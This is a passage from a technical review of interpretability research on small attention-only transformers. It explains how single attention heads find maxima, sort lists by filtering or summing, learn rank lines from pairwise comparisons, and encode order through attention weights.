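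The cubic proof also works for longer lists. It proved average accuracies of 94.1% for finding the largest of 5 numbers, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20, each in under two minutes. Running the model on every sequence of 20 numbers would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

### Compact proofs since 2024

Later work has treated compact proofs as a general standard for judging explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because they reward both accuracy, measured by the tightness of the bound, and simplicity, measured by the length of the proof. Researchers have also applied the method to models that compute group operations, such as modular addition, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

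A person still had to write the proof for each new model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a paper from June 2026, outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer. If the error at layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon_{l-1}$, and layer $l$ can stretch differences by a factor of at most $c_l$, then

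$$\varepsilon_l \le c_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + r_l$$

where $r_l$ is the new error at that layer. Part of $r_l$ comes from interactions, meaning that several latents together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects.

The researchers then trained crosscoders on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, adding a penalty on these interactions. When they kept only the strongest latent at each neuron for each token in one MLP layer, they preserved 63% of the benefit of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty. The procedure gives informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but its bounds for a whole model are still vacuous. Its explicit formula for interactions covers only MLP layers, so the procedure doesn't solve the problem of the OV table in an attention-only model.

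*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, sets a different standard. An explanation should yield an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its weights, that is at least as precise as running the model on random examples with the same amount of computation. The models ARC has studied most are small recurrent networks, not transformers, that output the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, which handles lists of three. In one with 432 parameters, which handles lists of ten, they found neurons that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest apart from one omitted number, but they could not turn these findings into an estimate that met the standard. Hilton (2026) still described such models as remarkably hard to interpret fully in an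 August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

The max-of-four transformers have about 8,300 parameters each, so size alone does not explain the difference. Their advantage is that a single direction describes almost all of the score table. The tests also differed. A lower bound of 95.3% on an accuracy of 99.92% is far less precise than an estimate from a large random sample.

### Two ways for one head to sort a list

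At a bootcamp in January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained attention-only models to sort lists of small whole numbers. Each had one layer, one head, no normalisation and about 15,000 parameters. They compared three set-ups:

| Attention | Lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ten distinct numbers from 0 to 14 | Sorted every possible set of numbers |
| Causal | Ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | 98.6% of random lists, 96.8% of hard lists |
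| Bidirectional | One to ten numbers from 0 to 9, repeats allowed | 100% in initial tests, then two errors in a million further lists |

With causal attention, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The causal models read the list and a separator, then output the sorted numbers one at a time, reading each output before producing the next. With bidirectional attention, every position can attend to every other. The bidirectional model outputs the whole sorted list at once, with the $k$-th output at the $k$-th position, so it never reads its own outputs. The hard lists often contain many repeats of only a few distinct numbers.

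The causal model for distinct numbers uses attention as a filter. Suppose the list is 8, 3, 5 and the model has just output 3. It attends only to numbers larger than 3, and more to 5 than to 8. The OV circuit copies the attended numbers, so the next output is 5. In a table of attention scores with a row for each last output and a column for each attended number, the high scores fill a triangle above the diagonal. *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (Bagiński and Kolly, 2023) found the same pattern, which was clearest in models with a single head.

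The filter has one flaw. After outputting a number, the model attends more to that same number in the list than to numbers six or more steps above it, even though the correct next number can be six steps up. Only nine sets of ten distinct numbers contain a gap that large. The model sorts all nine correctly, but its loss was highest on one of them, the numbers 0 and 6 to 14. Qi and Zhong think the model succeeds on these sets because all nine were in its training data, so its success may depend partly on memorization.

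Repeated numbers cause a more basic problem. If the list contains two 3s, the number after the first 3 is another 3, which the filter excludes. The model could fix this by using position. If the list has as many larger numbers as there are places left to fill, the model should move on to the next larger number. Otherwise, it should repeat the last one. The trained models did not seem to learn this correction cleanly.

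The bidirectional model uses a method that does not depend on previous outputs. For a list $a_0, \dots, a_{n-1}$, the logit for each candidate answer $x$ follows the formula

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \min(0,\, a_i - x) + \left(k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)x$$

where $k$ is the place in the sorted list, counting from 0. Each number in the list lowers the logits of all candidates larger than itself, and the last term favours large candidates more strongly at later places.

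For the smaller number in the list [3, 10], $k = 0$. The formula gives $f_0(3) = 0 + 1.5 = 1.5$ and $f_0(10) = -7 + 5 = -2$, and the highest value over all candidates is at 3. For the larger number, $k = 1$, which gives $f_1(3) = 0 + 4.5 = 4.5$ and $f_1(10) = -7 + 15 = 8$. Beyond 10, both numbers lower the logit, as in $f_1(12) = -9 - 2 + 18 = 7$, so the highest value is at 10.

In general, the slope of $f_k$ at $x$ is $k + \tfrac{1}{2}$ minus the number of list items below $x$, so the function rises while at most $k$ items lie below $x$ and falls when more than $k$ do. It peaks at the item in place $k$, even if the list contains repeats.

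A single head can compute this sum. It attends almost equally to the numbers in the list, and for each number $a_i$, the OV circuit adds $\min(0, a_i - x)$ to the logit of each $x$, up to scaling and a multiple of $x$. The remaining term comes from a start token. Attending to this token raises the logits of larger numbers in proportion to their size, and the attention it gets, relative to the list, increases roughly linearly with $k$. Dividing the logits by the softmax denominator does not change which one is highest.

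The trained model differs from this description in two ways. It attends less to 9s, which makes little difference because $\min(0, 9-x)$ is zero for every candidate from 0 to 9. For the first place in the sorted list, it attends more to smaller numbers, so it does compare sizes in the attention weights there.

### A model that mixes the two methods

The causal model for lists with repeats did worst of the three. This result surprised Qi and Zhong, since the model only had to handle lists of ten and could use its previous outputs. They tentatively suggest that it mixes filtering with summing. In its score table, attention among the numbers 0 to 4 is fairly even, as the summing method requires, while the numbers 5 to 9 show part of the triangle that filtering produces. The triangle appears early in training, and the model then moves only partway towards even attention.

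They also trained a causal model whose query vector did not depend on the last output, which made filtering impossible. The average loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, accuracy rose to 100%, and the OV circuit wrote bent lines like those in the bidirectional model. Access to the previous output had therefore made training worse. This supports their view that filtering is easier to start learning but harder to get right with repeats. The score table is the main evidence that a single model contains both methods.

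The errors are consistent with the summing formula. Given five 1s and five 9s, the causal model output five 1s, an 8 and four 9s. A head that only copied numbers from the list would not be expected to output an 8. But under the formula, 8 ranks just below the correct 9 at that position, with $f_5(8) = 9$ and $f_5(9) = 9.5$. Given six 8s and four 9s, the model output one 8 too many, and the formula again separates the right answer from the wrong one by only 0.5. A small distortion in the attention weights could reverse the ranking in either case.

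### Does only the difference matter?

In principle, a sorting model can treat 10 and 12 exactly as it treats 40 and 42, because which of two numbers $a$ and $b$ comes first depends only on $a - b$. If a score table depends only on this difference, its entries are constant along every line parallel to the diagonal, except perhaps near the smallest and largest numbers. The max-of-four models also depend approximately on differences alone, because their scores rise at a steady average rate and the softmax cancels any constant added to a whole row. The summing method depends only on differences because it uses $\min(0, a_i - x)$.

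Correct answers don't require the rule, though, because any scores that rise with size put the numbers in the right order. A learned table can have a different step between each pair of neighbours. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) gives reasons to expect such irregularities. Its models have one attention layer and no MLP layers, usually with two heads and layer normalisation. They sort ten distinct numbers from 0 to 50 by the filtering method.

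In their main model, both heads at first copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later in training, they divide the vocabulary into separate blocks, and each head copies only the numbers in its own blocks. The same difference between two numbers can then involve different heads in different parts of the vocabulary. The researchers split the score tables into regions according to these blocks. In regions where the next number was usually close to the last output, the average loss was between 0.02 and 0.04. In regions that matter only for large gaps, which were rare in training, it was between 0.30 and 0.62. In one of these regions, the scores rose towards larger numbers when they should have fallen. The model therefore approximates comparison well for gaps that were common in training, but much less well for rare ones.

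Models trained on more closely spaced numbers also learn steeper scores, which are needed for softmax attention to separate those numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals measured the average slope of the score tables, relative to the overall size of their entries, in models trained on lists with different average gaps. The slope multiplied by the average gap stayed near 0.47 while the gap varied by a factor of ten. The researchers did not change the slopes directly to test the effect on sorting, so the finding is a correlation across trained models.

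Small gaps become unavoidable as lists get longer, because more numbers must fit into the same range. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) show how this affects larger models, which have two layers with one head each, MLP layers and no position information. All learned to sort random lists of 16 distinct numbers perfectly. Some used only the first layer's attention and failed on longer random lists and on lists of consecutive numbers, even short ones. The models that used attention in both layers sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

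In the two-layer solution, attention in the first layer appears to supply an upper limit for the next number. Attention in the second layer then searches between the last output and that limit. At typical gaps, the first layer attends most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5% of the time. The second layer's scores depend almost entirely on the output of the first MLP layer, so an attention-only model would have to pass the limit to the second layer some other way.

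Random starting weights determined which solution a model learned, and Gatmiry and colleagues could control the outcome by changing the scale of those weights. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 models learned to use both layers' attention. All of them did when the team raised the second layer's scale to 0.013, and none did when it instead raised the first layer's to 0.012. When the team trained similar models to find the minimum of a list, those that used only the first layer's attention did better on longer lists. The two-layer solution did poorly when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in long lists, but it did better on some lists with repeated numbers.

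### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to the others, so it reveals a size comparison only if the comparison affects those weights, as it does in the max-of-four models and in sorting by filtering. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) describes another example, in which small transformers learned through reinforcement learning to sort a sequence by swapping neighbouring items. Their attention weights encode a global order of the tokens.

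When a model sorts by summing, its attention map is almost flat across the list. The comparison is in the OV table, where the row for 3 bends at 3 and the row for 8 bends at 8, so the map alone could make the head seem to average the numbers without comparing them. The OV circuit is linear, but its rows can bend because each number has its own learned embedding. The model sums these rows and answers with the number that has the largest logit.

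As with the two-number comparisons in the previous section, freezing the attention pattern would show which of the two methods a model uses. If we replace the model's attention pattern with one from a different list of the same length, a model that sorts by summing should still give roughly the right answer, except in the first position, while a model that sorts by filtering should fail.

Coefficients also have to be interpreted differently in each model. In the max-of-four models, the largest number has the largest coefficient. In sorting by filtering, the smallest number above the last output has the largest coefficient. In sorting by summing, the coefficients are nearly equal, and the vectors they multiply carry the information about size.

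Even a map that clearly depends on size may not show how a head affects the output. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained a model on lists of more closely and evenly spaced numbers, one head copied numbers while the other lowered the logits of the numbers it attended to. The two heads had similar score tables but opposite effects. Replacing the suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the loss, so this head only sharpened an answer the copying head had already determined.

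Gatmiry and colleagues found a different mismatch in their models that use only one layer's attention. The number with the most attention was sometimes not the next one in the sorted list, yet the model still answered correctly. They suggest that attention selects a few candidates and the MLP layers help choose among them. An attention-only model with one layer would have to choose among them using the values its OV circuit writes and the final comparison of logits.

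## Ranking entities along a line: models trained on pairwise comparisons

The models in the previous section saw whole lists of numbers and learned to score them by size. A model can also learn an order from pairs alone. Suppose it learns only that A outranks B, B outranks C, C outranks D and D outranks E. Concluding from this that B outranks D is a transitive inference. The items are arbitrary letters or images, so "magnitude" in this section means an item's rank, not the coefficient on its vector.

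Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* that humans, pigeons, rats and monkeys can all make transitive inferences. Accuracy usually rises with the distance in rank between the two items, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. If learners chained facts together, distant pairs would be harder because they require longer chains. A common explanation for the effect is that the learner stores each item as a point on a line and compares the two points, which are easier to distinguish when they are further apart.

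### Why small weights favour a line

Training on neighbouring pairs can produce such a line without explicit pressure to form one. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, argues this for a simplified model. The items are numbered from lowest to highest, and item $i$ has a vector $h_i$ and a score $s_i = w^\top h_i$ along a fixed unit direction $w$. The model ranks the item with the higher score above the other. Training requires each item's score to exceed the score of the item just below it by at least $g$. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the shortest vectors that meet this requirement.

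Any part of $h_i$ perpendicular to $w$ makes the vector longer without changing its score. In the cheapest solution, every vector therefore lies along $w$, and the remaining problem is to minimise $\sum_i s_i^2$ with every gap $s_{i+1} - s_i$ at least $g$. For $N$ items, the identity

$$N\sum_i s_i^2 = \sum_{i<j}(s_j - s_i)^2 + \Big(\sum_i s_i\Big)^2$$

gives the answer. The last term is zero when the scores are centred on zero. Each difference $s_j - s_i$ is a sum of the gaps between the two items, so the other term is smallest when every gap equals $g$. The solution is a rank line with equal spacing:

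$$s_i = g\left(i - \frac{N+1}{2}\right)$$

For five items and $g = 1$, the scores of A to E are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Neighbours differ by 1, while B and D, which never appeared together in training, differ by 2, and A and E differ by 4. The untrained pairs get larger margins than the trained ones, which is the symbolic distance effect.

This argument assumes that the model has only scores to work with. A model might instead learn a separate weight for each pair it has seen, which would reveal nothing about new pairs. To see how the two compare, suppose a readout has one weight for each item in first place, one for each item in second place, and one for each ordered pair. It must output 1 when the first item outranks its neighbour and −1 when the order is reversed. With five items, the rank scores alone cost 20 in squared weights, 10 for each place. The eight pair weights alone cost only 8.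 The cheapest solution combines the two and costs 5.6:

| Pair | Output from rank scores alone | Output from scores and pair weights |
|---|---|---|
| AB (trained) | 1 | 1 |
| BC (trained) | 1 | 1 |
| AC | 2 | 0.6 |
| BD | 2 | 0.4 |
| AD | 3 | 0.8 |
| AE | 4 | 1.2 |

The combined solution still answers every new pair correctly, but with smaller margins. It also shows two patterns that psychologists sometimes find in people and animals. Performance is better on trained pairs than on new pairs at short distances (a memorization effect), and better on pairs that include the first or last item than on pairs from the middle (a terminal item effect).

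The rank scores are enough because the comparison is a sum of one term per item. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) calls such tasks additive and contrasts ordering with transitive equivalence, in which a learner infers that A matches C because both match B. Equivalence is not additive, and the paper proves that a class of models with fixed features cannot generalise on it. This resembles the earlier result that one attention head can compute which of two numbers is larger but not whether they are equal.

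*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) studies linear readouts trained with a squared penalty on their weights, and notes that many real relations that look ordered may not be transitive. A rank line cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because all three score differences would have to be positive, but they add up to zero.

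### An attention-only model trained on neighbouring pairs

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers trained on a transitive inference task* (Geerts, Clopath and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of transitive inference in an attention-only model. The model has two layers with eight heads each, and no MLP layers or normalisation. It ranks seven images of handwritten characters, which an image-recognition network first converts into vectors.

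Each input token holds two images side by side. The sequence begins with twelve pairs, each followed by a label of +1 or −1 for whether the first image ranks higher. A final pair is the query, and the sign of the model's output is its answer. During training, every query paired two images adjacent in the ranking. Testing covered all pairs, at distances from 1 to 6.

In the first experiment, seven images kept the same ranks throughout training, and the context contained only unrelated images. The model therefore had to store the order in its weights. After 14,000 training steps, it was above chance at every distance and more accurate for pairs further apart. It also did better on pairs that included the first or last item. There was no clear memorization effect. Transitive inference and the distance effect both appeared in ten runs with different random seeds.

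The team then applied principal component analysis to the final-layer vectors at the query token. The first component explained about 41% of the variance and separated pairs whose first item ranked higher from pairs whose second item did. The pairs lay along it roughly in order of signed distance, with pairs of neighbouring items near the centre and the most distant pairs at the two ends. The second component explained about 11% and seemed to reflect which item came second.

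### Does attention do the comparing?

This experiment does not show that attention compares the ranks, because the query token already contains both items. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the vectors of the two images, a linear map can compute

$$u^\top x_1 + v^\top x_2$$

When $u$ reads out an image's rank and $v = -u$, the result is the difference in rank. The appendix describes the readout as a single linear projection to one number. The residual stream also carries the query token's original vector through both layers to that projection, so the readout could solve the task with every attention head switched off.

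Two of the findings fit this simpler explanation. The absence of a clear memorization effect suggests that the model made little use of features specific to a pair, and a linear map of two images laid side by side has no such features. The modest 41% is also unsurprising, because the residual stream still holds the image features at the last layer, and much of the variance there may be unrelated to rank. Neither finding rules out a contribution from the heads.

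Even if the readout alone produced the result, the result would not be trivial, because the training pairs do not fully determine the linear map. They fix its output for items an odd number of places apart. For example, the output for AD must be AB − CB + CD, or 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For items an even number of places apart, the outputs can shift by a constant without affecting any trained pair. Raising the first-place scores of A, C, E and G by 3 and lowering the second-place scores of B, D and F by 3 leaves every neighbouring pair unchanged, but it moves the output for CA from −2 to 1, which has the wrong sign. Small weights make this constant zero. Geerts and colleagues used a weight decay of only $10^{-7}$, so the small initial weights may have mattered more than the penalty.

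The study ablated heads only in a different model, described below. Switching off all the heads in the first model, or freezing their attention patterns, would show whether it needs attention to compare items. A stricter test would put the two items in separate tokens, so that the model had to use attention to combine them. Even then, two heads could subtract the ranks with fixed attention patterns, so finding the items arranged by rank along a line would not be enough to show that the comparison happens in the softmax.

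### Reading the order from the context

In the second experiment, the ranks changed with every sequence, and the context listed all six neighbouring pairs in both orders with their labels. During training, the query was always one of those pairs. Accuracy on neighbouring pairs rose abruptly after about 12,000 training steps and became very high. On other pairs, the model was above chance only when at least one item was first or last in the order, so it performed at chance on pairs such as B and D.

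The model had learned an induction circuit, a two-layer mechanism that finds an earlier match and copies what followed it. In the first layer, heads at each label token attend to the token before it, which holds the pair that the label describes. In the second layer, heads at the query attend to the label whose pair matches the query and copy that label. This mechanism is lexical because it depends on which pair appears in the query, not on where the items rank. It works perfectly in training, where the answer to every query is already in the context.

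Geerts and colleagues suggest that the model handles the first and last items by learning that they always fall on the same side of a comparison. Partial matching would produce the same pattern. If the query AC attends equally to context pairs that share an item with it in the same position, AB and BC each contribute +1 and DC contributes −1, giving the correct total of +1. For BD, BC and CD each contribute +1, while BA and ED each contribute −1, so the total is zero. For AG, the only two matching pairs each contribute +1, so the total is +2.

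The final-layer vectors showed no sign of a rank line. The first component explained about 73% of the variance and separated the two answers for trained pairs, but neither of the first two components separated FD from DF.

The team tested whether the matching heads mattered by setting the output of one second-layer head at a time to zero. They scored each head by its induction strength, meaning its attention to the correct context token minus its average attention to the incorrect ones. Only zeroing head 4 caused a large drop in accuracy, despite its low induction strength. The team then removed all the second-layer heads except head 4 and one other. Accuracy was higher when the other head had greater induction strength, which suggests that the matching heads can substitute for one another. Head 4 appears to pass on information that they all depend on, but the ablations do not show what that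 information is.

Adding MLP layers did not help the model answer new pairs, so their absence did not cause the failure. When training included queries about non-adjacent pairs, the attention-only model learned to answer them above chance, though this took longer than learning adjacent pairs. The architecture can therefore infer an order from context, but training only on adjacent pairs did not require it to.

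The model trained on non-adjacent pairs showed no symbolic distance effect. One likely reason is that the training loss penalised the squared difference between the output and a target of +1 or −1, so training on distant pairs corrects an output of 4 for such a pair. A model can therefore make correct transitive inferences without showing a distance effect.

### Pre-training on linear regression

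In the third experiment, Geerts and colleagues first trained the attention-only model on a different task. Each of 50,000 sequences contained twelve slightly noisy examples of a random linear function, and the model had to predict the function's value at a new point. They tested it on the ranking task without further training.

This model could infer the order from the context, and it showed a distance effect and a terminal item effect. The first component explained about 72% of the variance and separated pairs by distance. The second explained about 9.3%. The team found no induction circuit, and attention was spread over many positions and heads.

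Linear regression helps because the smallest-weight linear function that fits the twelve labelled pairs is the rank difference derived above. But it is unclear how a two-layer model finds this function. Earlier work found that transformers trained on regression can learn to imitate gradient descent, which fits weights in small steps. In the standard construction each attention layer performs one step, so two layers would perform only two.

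Suppose the item vectors are perpendicular and the weights start at zero. In the first step, A gets a positive weight in the first position, because its only pair there has the label +1. B has one pair with +1 and one with −1, so its weight stays at zero. The outputs then have the same signs as the votes from partial matching. A second step separates B from C, and a third separates C from D. Rank information spreads inwards from the ends by one item per step, so two steps would leave C and E tied. The real image vectors overlap, and a trained model may do more than plain gradient descent, so the model's accuracy on the pair CE would help test this explanation. This inward spread might also contribute to the terminal item effect in the first experiment, where training ran for thousands of steps.

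Geerts and colleagues also gave language models ordering problems with 20 items and asked them to imagine the items on either a number line or a circle. Some problems contradicted real-world sizes, such as by stating that a pill is larger than a tomato. On these problems, the advantage of the number-line prompt grew with model size in Google's Gemma 3 family. The experiment changed only the prompt, so this is indirect evidence about the models' internal geometry.

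### A one-layer model with an MLP

In Singh's experiments, the two items occupy separate tokens with a question token between them, and the model answers at the second item's position. Attention therefore has to bring in the first item from its earlier position. The model has one layer with two attention heads, but it also has an MLP, which may take part in the comparison.

Singh trained the model on neighbouring pairs from orders of 10, 15 and 20 items and tested it on all other pairs. With 15 items, the correlation between an item's true rank and its position along the first principal component of the embeddings reached 0.96. The model's confidence, measured as the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, rose steadily with distance even where accuracy was at its maximum.

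The rank line did not last through training. Accuracy on the training pairs peaked almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs and the share of embedding variance on the first component rose together later, then fell as training continued. Singh took all measurements when accuracy on distant pairs was highest, so the correlation of 0.96 applies to that point in training.

Models trained without weight decay never formed a rank line, which supports the small-weights argument. The later decline is harder to reconcile with it, since one might expect further training with weight decay to bring the embeddings closer to the arrangement with the shortest item vectors. Singh notes that the argument describes the best solution, not the path training takes. The argument also covers only the length of the item vectors, whereas weight decay can shrink the attention and MLP weights too, so the network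 with the smallest weights overall may not have the shortest item vectors.

### Why the ends of the line stretch

In Singh's model with 15 items, the middle ranks bunch together and the two end items lie further out than equal spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to each end item appearing in only one training constraint, while every other item appears in two, which lets the ends drift outwards more easily. This explanation conflicts with the equal-gap result, whose derivation already accounts for end items having only one neighbour. Once the required gap is met, moving an end item further out lengthens its vector with no benefit.

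The stretch needs another cause, and the training loss can supply one. Singh's models did not train to a fixed gap. They used cross-entropy, which for two possible answers is a logistic loss, and this always rewards a slightly larger gap. Let $g_k = s_{k+1} - s_k$ be the gap above item $k$, and minimise

$$\sum_k \ln\left(1 + e^{-g_k}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay. Each training pair pushes its two items apart with a force of $\sigma(-g_k)$, which weakens as the gap grows. Weight decay pulls each item towards zero with a force of $\lambda s_i$. Now consider all the items above gap $k$ as a group. The pushes between members of the group cancel, so at the minimum

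$$\sigma(-g_k) = \lambda \sum_{i>k} s_i$$

The sum on the right is largest for gaps near the middle, where the group contains all the items with positive scores and few or none with negative scores. The middle pairs must therefore exert the strongest push, which requires the smallest gaps.

For five items and $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are about −2.15, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.15. The end gaps are 1.30 and the inner gaps 0.85. With weaker decay, $\lambda = 0.01$, the gaps grow to 2.88 and 2.47. As $\lambda$ shrinks further, the gaps keep growing, but the difference between them approaches $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, so the spacing becomes relatively more even. This difference is larger for longer orders. With 15 items, the difference between the end and middle gaps approaches $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

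This calculation shows that a smooth loss with weight decay is enough to produce the stretch, but not that this is what produced it in Singh's model. Those experiments used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its adaptive gradient steps and so may not settle at this minimum. The MLP could also change the geometry.

### Ordered words in a language model

Singh also looked for rank lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small pretrained language model, using the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and a set of size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". For digits, the second component had a correlation of about 0.81 with rank, while the first mainly separated 0 from the other digits. The directions that best predicted rank in the three domains were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the model does not seem to use one general direction for order.

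For the months of the year, the correlation was only 0.41, which Singh attributes to the calendar being a cycle. This is weak evidence for a cycle or any other structure, because with twelve items, unrelated data would give a correlation at least that large on a single component about one time in five. A perfect circle could give any value up to about 0.79, depending on its orientation. Singh describes the whole probe as correlational, and it does not test whether the model uses these directions to compare anything.

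### A task that does not need attention to rank

In *Boule or Baguette?* (February 2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan trained a one-layer, one-head transformer with an MLP on transitive inference, using items arranged in several separate chains. When the model had to answer directly, its attention weights on the two items became close to equal. Their mathematical analysis therefore treats attention as a plain average and the MLP as the part that solves the task.

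However, the model could succeed at this task by detecting whether two items belong to the same chain, a form of equivalence, without deciding which item ranks higher. In every positive example, the first item came before the second in the same chain. In every negative example, the items came from different chains, and the researchers left out reversed pairs for simplicity.

Equal attention would make ranking impossible in this model. It has no position information or residual connections, so the MLP receives only the attention head's output, which is the same for AB and BA when the attention weights are equal. If the training data had included reversed pairs, the attention weights would have had to become unequal for the model to tell the two orders apart.

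### Stored ranks and step-by-step reasoning

In November 2026, Russin and colleagues compared two ways of making transitive inferences. In what they call the geometric strategy, a learner stores each item's rank and compares the ranks. In the algebraic strategy, it works through the given facts one at a time.

The two strategies predict opposite effects of distance on accuracy. If the comparison of stored ranks has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of a correct answer at distance $d$ is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 3$, this rises from 63% for neighbours to 98% at distance 6. Working through facts takes more steps for distant pairs, and each step can fail. If the learner starts from one item and walks in a random direction until it reaches the other item or an end, it takes $(n - 1 + d)/4$ steps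 on average for non-adjacent pairs in an order of $n$ items. With nine items, that is 2.5 steps at distance 2 and 3.5 at distance 6.

Four-layer transformers with MLP layers were first trained to reason step by step about orders given in the context, then fine-tuned on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items. The models answered distant pairs more accurately than close ones on the fixed order, but less accurately on new orders given in the context. Forty human participants showed the same reversal, as did 15 of 18 language models. Training used no weight decay, so a distance effect can arise without an explicit penalty on large weights.

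The regression-trained model in Geerts and colleagues' study showed the usual distance effect for an order it had just read in context. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on whether the model compares positions or follows a chain, not simply on whether the order is stored in the weights or given in the context.

Russin and colleagues also intervened on the models' internal vectors, which neither Singh nor Geerts and colleagues did for a rank line. They found the direction that encoded the items' ranks in a familiar order and erased it at every layer. Direct answers about that order became much less accurate, but answers after step-by-step reasoning were largely unaffected. Disabling two heads that read facts from the context had the opposite effect. Erasing a rank direction or disabling 32 of the 4,096 heads in Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model, gave similar results.

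This is good evidence that the models use a rank direction, but it does not show that training on neighbours alone creates one, because the small transformers in the erasure experiment were trained on pairs at every tested distance. Erasing a direction from every layer also does not show whether attention heads or MLP layers compare the ranks.

A further experiment suggests that the two strategies compete during learning. The team fine-tuned models on a fixed order and let them reason step by step, but disabled the two context-reading heads throughout. These models later did better than models with intact heads on non-adjacent pairs from the fixed order, but worse on new orders given in the context. Access to the facts in the context had apparently reduced the need to store the ranks. The model in Geerts and colleagues' second experiment also had no need to store them, because it could copy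 every training answer from the context.

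## Marking order by how strongly each entity's vector is weighted

Suppose a model reads two letters and only has to remember which came first, rather than work out how items rank, as the models in the previous section did. Neither letter is larger than the other, so "magnitude" in this section means the size of the coefficient on an item's vector. A head that attends more to the first position gives the first letter more weight in its output, and this difference can record the order.

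Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors that the head writes for A and B. If the first position gets weight $p$ and the second gets $q = 1 - p$, the outputs for the two orders are

$$r_{AB} = p\,a + q\,b \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_{BA} = q\,a + p\,b$$

The two weighted sums differ by $(p-q)(a-b)$, so they are distinct whenever the weights $p$ and $q$ are unequal and the letters' vectors $a$ and $b$ are different. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 require a gap of only $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85, between the two attention scores.

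### When the order can be recovered

If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the inner products of $0.7a + 0.3b$ with $a$ and $b$ are 0.7 and 0.3, and the larger one marks the first letter. Overlap between the vectors shrinks this margin. For unit vectors with inner product $c$,

$$\langle r_{AB}, a\rangle - \langle r_{AB}, b\rangle = (p-q)(1-c)$$

With $c = 0.5$ the two readings are 0.85 and 0.65, and with $c = 0.9$ they are 0.97 and 0.93. The order is still right, but a small disturbance elsewhere in the residual stream could now reverse it.

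Unequal vector lengths can reverse the order even without any disturbance. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, and $b$ is twice as long as $a$. For the input "A, B", the readings are 0.7 and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which would put B first. The readout has to correct for this by dividing each reading by the squared length of its vector.

A readout must also identify which letters are present, and other items in the vocabulary can interfere with this. If a third letter C has the unit vector halfway between perpendicular $a$ and $b$, C's reading for "A, B" is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. That is slightly more than A's 0.70, so a readout that picks the largest value would return C, which is not in the input. Interference is most extreme when the vocabulary consists of numbers whose vectors lie on a perfect rank line, each equal to the number times one fixed direction. Then "1, 8" and "4, 1" both produce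 3.1 along that direction, and the model cannot distinguish them.

Repeated items are less of a problem for pairs. The input "A, A" gives $0.7a + 0.3a = a$, and no other pair gives the same result if the vectors are perpendicular. But "A" alone and "A, A, A" also give $a$, because softmax weights add up to one. The code therefore preserves proportions but not counts, unless some other token receives part of the attention.

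If a sequence of three items contains repeats, its order may not be recoverable from the weighted sum. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a different sum for each of the six orders of A, B and C, but they give the same sum, $0.5a + 0.5b$, for "A, B, B" and "B, A, A". Weights in the ratio 4:2:1 avoid this. Each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the first item always has the largest coefficient, whatever repeats follow. However, the weights shrink quickly, and with nine items the last gets 1/511 of the attention.

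### Attention that depends on the items as well

A head that attends only by size cannot record order. In the earlier example with $b = 2$, such a head gave the 5 a weight of 0.98 for both "5, 3" and "3, 5".

Many heads could fall between the two extremes. Suppose the attention score of an item is the sum of a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on its identity. Let $\tau$ be the advantage of the first position over the second, and $\delta$ the advantage of A over B. The coefficient on $a$ is then

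$$\sigma(\delta + \tau) \text{ when A comes first,} \qquad \sigma(\delta - \tau) \text{ when A comes second}$$

These differ whenever $\tau$ is not zero, so the output contains a trace of the order. But the rule "the larger coefficient came first" works for both orders only if $\tau > |\delta|$. With $\tau = 0.85$ and $\delta = 2$, the coefficient on $a$ is 0.95 when A comes first and 0.76 when it comes second, so A has the larger coefficient both times. A later layer could still recover the order, but it would need a threshold between 0.76 and 0.95 for this pair.

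The blog post *visualizing small attention only transformers* writes out the output of one head that reads two tokens. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the token vectors and $\text{pos}_1$ and $\text{pos}_2$ for the position vectors, it is

$$W_{OV}\big(p\,(e_1 + \text{pos}_1) + (1-p)(e_2 + \text{pos}_2)\big)$$

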